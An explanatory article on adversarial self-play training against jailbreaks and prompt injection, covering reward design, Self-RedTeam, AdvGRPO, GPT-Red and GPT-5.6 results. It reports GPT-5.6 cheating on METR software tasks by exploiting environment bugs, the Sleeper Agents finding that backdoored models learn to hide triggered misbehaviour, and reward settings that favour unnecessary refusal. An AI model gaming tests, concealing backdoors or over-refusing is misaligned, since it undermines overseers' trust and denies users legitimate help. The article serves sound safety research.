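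The actual training therefore uses a different payoff. Half the requests given to the attacker are harmless. The attacker rewrites these to sound dangerous and is rewarded if the defender refuses them. The defender gains $r_h$ for each harmless reply and loses $r_h$ for each harmful one. It also gains $r_f$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses $r_f$ otherwise.

If $r_h = r_f = 1$, a defender earns 2 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, 0 for refusing a harmless request, and −2 for giving a harmful answer. A defender that refused everything would earn the maximum of 2 on every request if all requests were harmful, but would average only 1 if half were harmless. With that even mix, a defender that can tell the two kinds apart still earns 2.

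Defenders can't always tell them apart. If a request is harmful with probability $p$, and answering a harmful request produces a harmful reply, refusing earns more whenever

$$p > \frac{r_f}{r_h + 2r_f}.$$

With equal weights, the threshold is one third, so the defender does best to refuse even a request that has only a 40 percent chance of being harmful. If $r_f$ is zero, the threshold is zero and refusing everything is optimal again. The designers decide, knowingly or not, how much unnecessary refusal to accept when they set these weights.

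Rewarding models for answering harmless requests did not always stop them from refusing such requests. In Self-RedTeam, both roles reason privately before they write. When Liu and colleagues removed this reasoning from training with Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered 52.8 percent of disguised harmless requests. With the full method, which also includes training on ordinary conversations, it answered 93.6 percent.

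AdvGRPO mixes ordinary harmless requests into the defender's training and has a judge score how helpful the replies are. After training against an attacker with 7 billion parameters, the defender answered 95.6 percent of the harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark that look harmful, the same share as before training. On similar requests from another benchmark, WildJailbreak, the share fell from 99.2 to 95.6 percent. A stronger attacker with 14 billion parameters produced a defender that resisted attacks better but answered only 88.8 percent of these requests, so some of the extra robustness may have come from refusing more often.

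A defence that does nothing can also get credit for the target model's own refusals. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform on which separate attack and defence programs compete over a target model. One minimal defence had a perfect record over 30 rounds without blocking any attacks, because the target refused them all unaided. The platform now reports a second rate that counts only the attacks the defence itself stopped.

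### Fixed attacks compared with adaptive ones

Self-RedTeam's most direct evidence for training against an adaptive attacker is a comparison on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Liu and colleagues trained one version on a fixed set of attacks and another by self-play, and gave both the same extra training on ordinary conversations. They report that self-play improved safety by a further 17.33 percent. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on five of the tests. Disguised attacks are requests rewritten to hide their purpose.

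| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| HarmBench, disguised | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

The 17.33 percent figure averages relative changes over 11 measures, which makes the benefit look more even than it was. The fall from 0.3 percent to zero on plain requests counts as a 100 percent improvement, and without it the average would be about 9 percent. The results on disguised attacks are better evidence, especially the fall from 50.5 to 37.2 percent on WildJailbreak. On DAN, a set of prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules, self-play gave no advantage.

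Liu and colleagues also attacked the finished models with three outside methods that adapt to their target. PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, succeeded 21.8 percent of the time against the original Qwen2.5-14B and 10.8 percent against the self-play version. The success rate of AutoDAN, which searches for effective prompts, fell from 17.0 to 10.5 percent. That of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, fell only from 76 to 66 percent. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so its resistance apparently carried over less well to conversations. The models that judged these attacks were different from the one that supplied the training rewards, so it is unlikely that the defender had only learned to produce responses that its training judge scored well.

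It is unclear which of the two methods is better, because evaluations of Self-RedTeam differ so much. Bullwinkel and colleagues list lower attack success rates for AdvGRPO than for Self-RedTeam on the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. On DAN, the rates are 25.7 percent for AdvGRPO and 36.6 percent for Self-RedTeam. But they took the Self-RedTeam figures from a third team's paper, and Liu and colleagues themselves report 22.2 percent. The share of harmless XSTest requests answered also differs, at 82.8 percent in one account and 96.0 percent in the other.

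Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests of their own method are more useful. They normally train the attacker alone before training it against the defender. When they skipped the solo training, the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the trained defender rose from 21.8 to 32.1 percent, although results varied widely between runs. The untrained attacker's attempts were so weak that the defender could deflect nearly all of them and had little to learn from. Coevolution researchers call this disengagement. Attacker size also mattered. The success rate was 31.7 percent after training against the smaller attacker and 21.2 percent after training against the larger one.

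AdvGRPO needed fixed rules as well as learned judges for both the attacker and the defender. Some attackers answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt that would lead the defender to answer it, so AdvGRPO gave attackers zero reward if their output looked like such an answer. It also gave the defender zero reward for switching to a different alphabet from the request's, which could otherwise have been an easy way to evade the judge.

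### GPT-5.6 against held-out attacks

GPT-Red was the adversary in a much larger training run. It started from GPT-5.5 and trained against earlier OpenAI models, using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6. Beigi and colleagues followed the same order in their reward audit. The success of GPT-5.6 is therefore evidence for using attacks from an adversary that has already been trained, not for letting the adversary keep learning alongside the final model.

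OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each domain, and the entire coding-agent domain, out of training for use as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of attacks on these tests, though grading errors made a perfect score impossible on some of them. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. Resistance to this class rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6.

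In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI models in scenarios from a public competition on indirect injection. Its success rate fell with each new model. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates of 3.77 percent for Sol, the largest version, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, the two smaller ones. For direct injections against Sol, the rate was about 0.05 percent.

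These rates are per attempt, and a real attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.77 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are much harder than others, but a determined attacker can still get through when the rate per attempt is low.

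The bigger problem is that GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by GPT-Red, the attacker in this exercise. The scenarios were new and GPT-Red could revise its attacks, so the exercise does test whether resistance carries over to new situations, but not whether it holds against a new attacker like those that beat KataGo's defenders. GPT-5.6 may have improved partly by learning GPT-Red's usual attacks, and GPT-Red had no chance to train against GPT-5.6 in return.

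GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, apart from one that the grader misjudged. These attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but they were written for older models, and people couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. The human attackers were also much weaker than GPT-Red, succeeding against GPT-5.1 in 13 percent of scenarios, compared with 84 percent for GPT-Red.

OpenAI also checked whether the defender had used an easy exploit, refusing more often. It reports that tests for unnecessary refusals gave no sign that this explained the gains, and that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected.

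### Attackers from outside the loop

Attackers who adapt to the finished model can find weaknesses that fixed tests miss. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked a range of published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to help with something it is supposed to refuse) and prompt injections. Most of the defences had looked strong against fixed collections of attacks, and most failed once the attackers adapted to them. OpenAI cites this work as a reason for building GPT-Red, because a model trained on a limited set of attacks can learn those patterns and remain vulnerable to others.

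Outside attackers tested GPT-5.6, but mainly with jailbreaks. According to the system card, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran several rounds of tests for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign. It found some for cybersecurity in every round up to the launch, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

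This happened even though OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially let the model complete 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks despite all the safeguards. After repairs, the model completed none of them with the same jailbreak. As with the ring attacks in Go, developers could stop particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness. However, the institute could read the exact policy wording, the monitoring system's reasoning, and that system's verdicts in real time, none of which ordinary attackers would have.

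GPT-Red trained mainly on prompt injections and less on jailbreaks, where its benefits seem to have been smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0 percent of known injections delivered through searches and other tools, up from 69.7 percent for GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, however, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats the jailbreak results as only a rough guide, but they fit the pattern in image classifiers, where resistance to one type of attack gives limited protection against others.

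Resistance to injections also did not stop GPT-5.6 from exploiting proxies itself. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tested Sol on software tasks and detected an unusually high rate of cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment. Because of this, METR did not regard the score as a robust measure of the model's ability. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may come partly from training the model to be more persistent. GPT-Red earned its reward for making defenders follow the wrong instructions, not for catching them cheating, so its attacks did little to train GPT-5.6 not to cheat.

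For later models, the published figures come mostly from OpenAI. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, including some written by human red-teamers, with fewer unnecessary refusals. These results suggest continued progress, but an outside team's attempt to break the finished model would be stronger evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attackers.

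### Behaviour that the attacks never trigger

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that the attacker brings out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. After several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, the models still misbehaved when they saw the cue.

The adversarial training seemed to teach the models to recognise the cue more precisely instead of teaching them to stop misbehaving. Red-team prompts sometimes brought out the bad behaviour without containing the real cue, and training penalised the models for it. A model could avoid this penalty by never misbehaving or by misbehaving only when the real cue was present. Suppose a model misbehaves every time it sees the cue and on 5 percent of attacks that lack it. Training could reduce the 5 percent to zero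 and leave the response to the cue unchanged. The attacker would then find no bad behaviour, and the training would appear to have worked.

The researchers planted this behaviour, so ordinary training might not produce it. But the experiment shows how the second premise can fail even when the judge recognises every failure it sees. More rounds would help only if the attacker happened to find the cue, and each round that missed it could train the model to hide the behaviour better.
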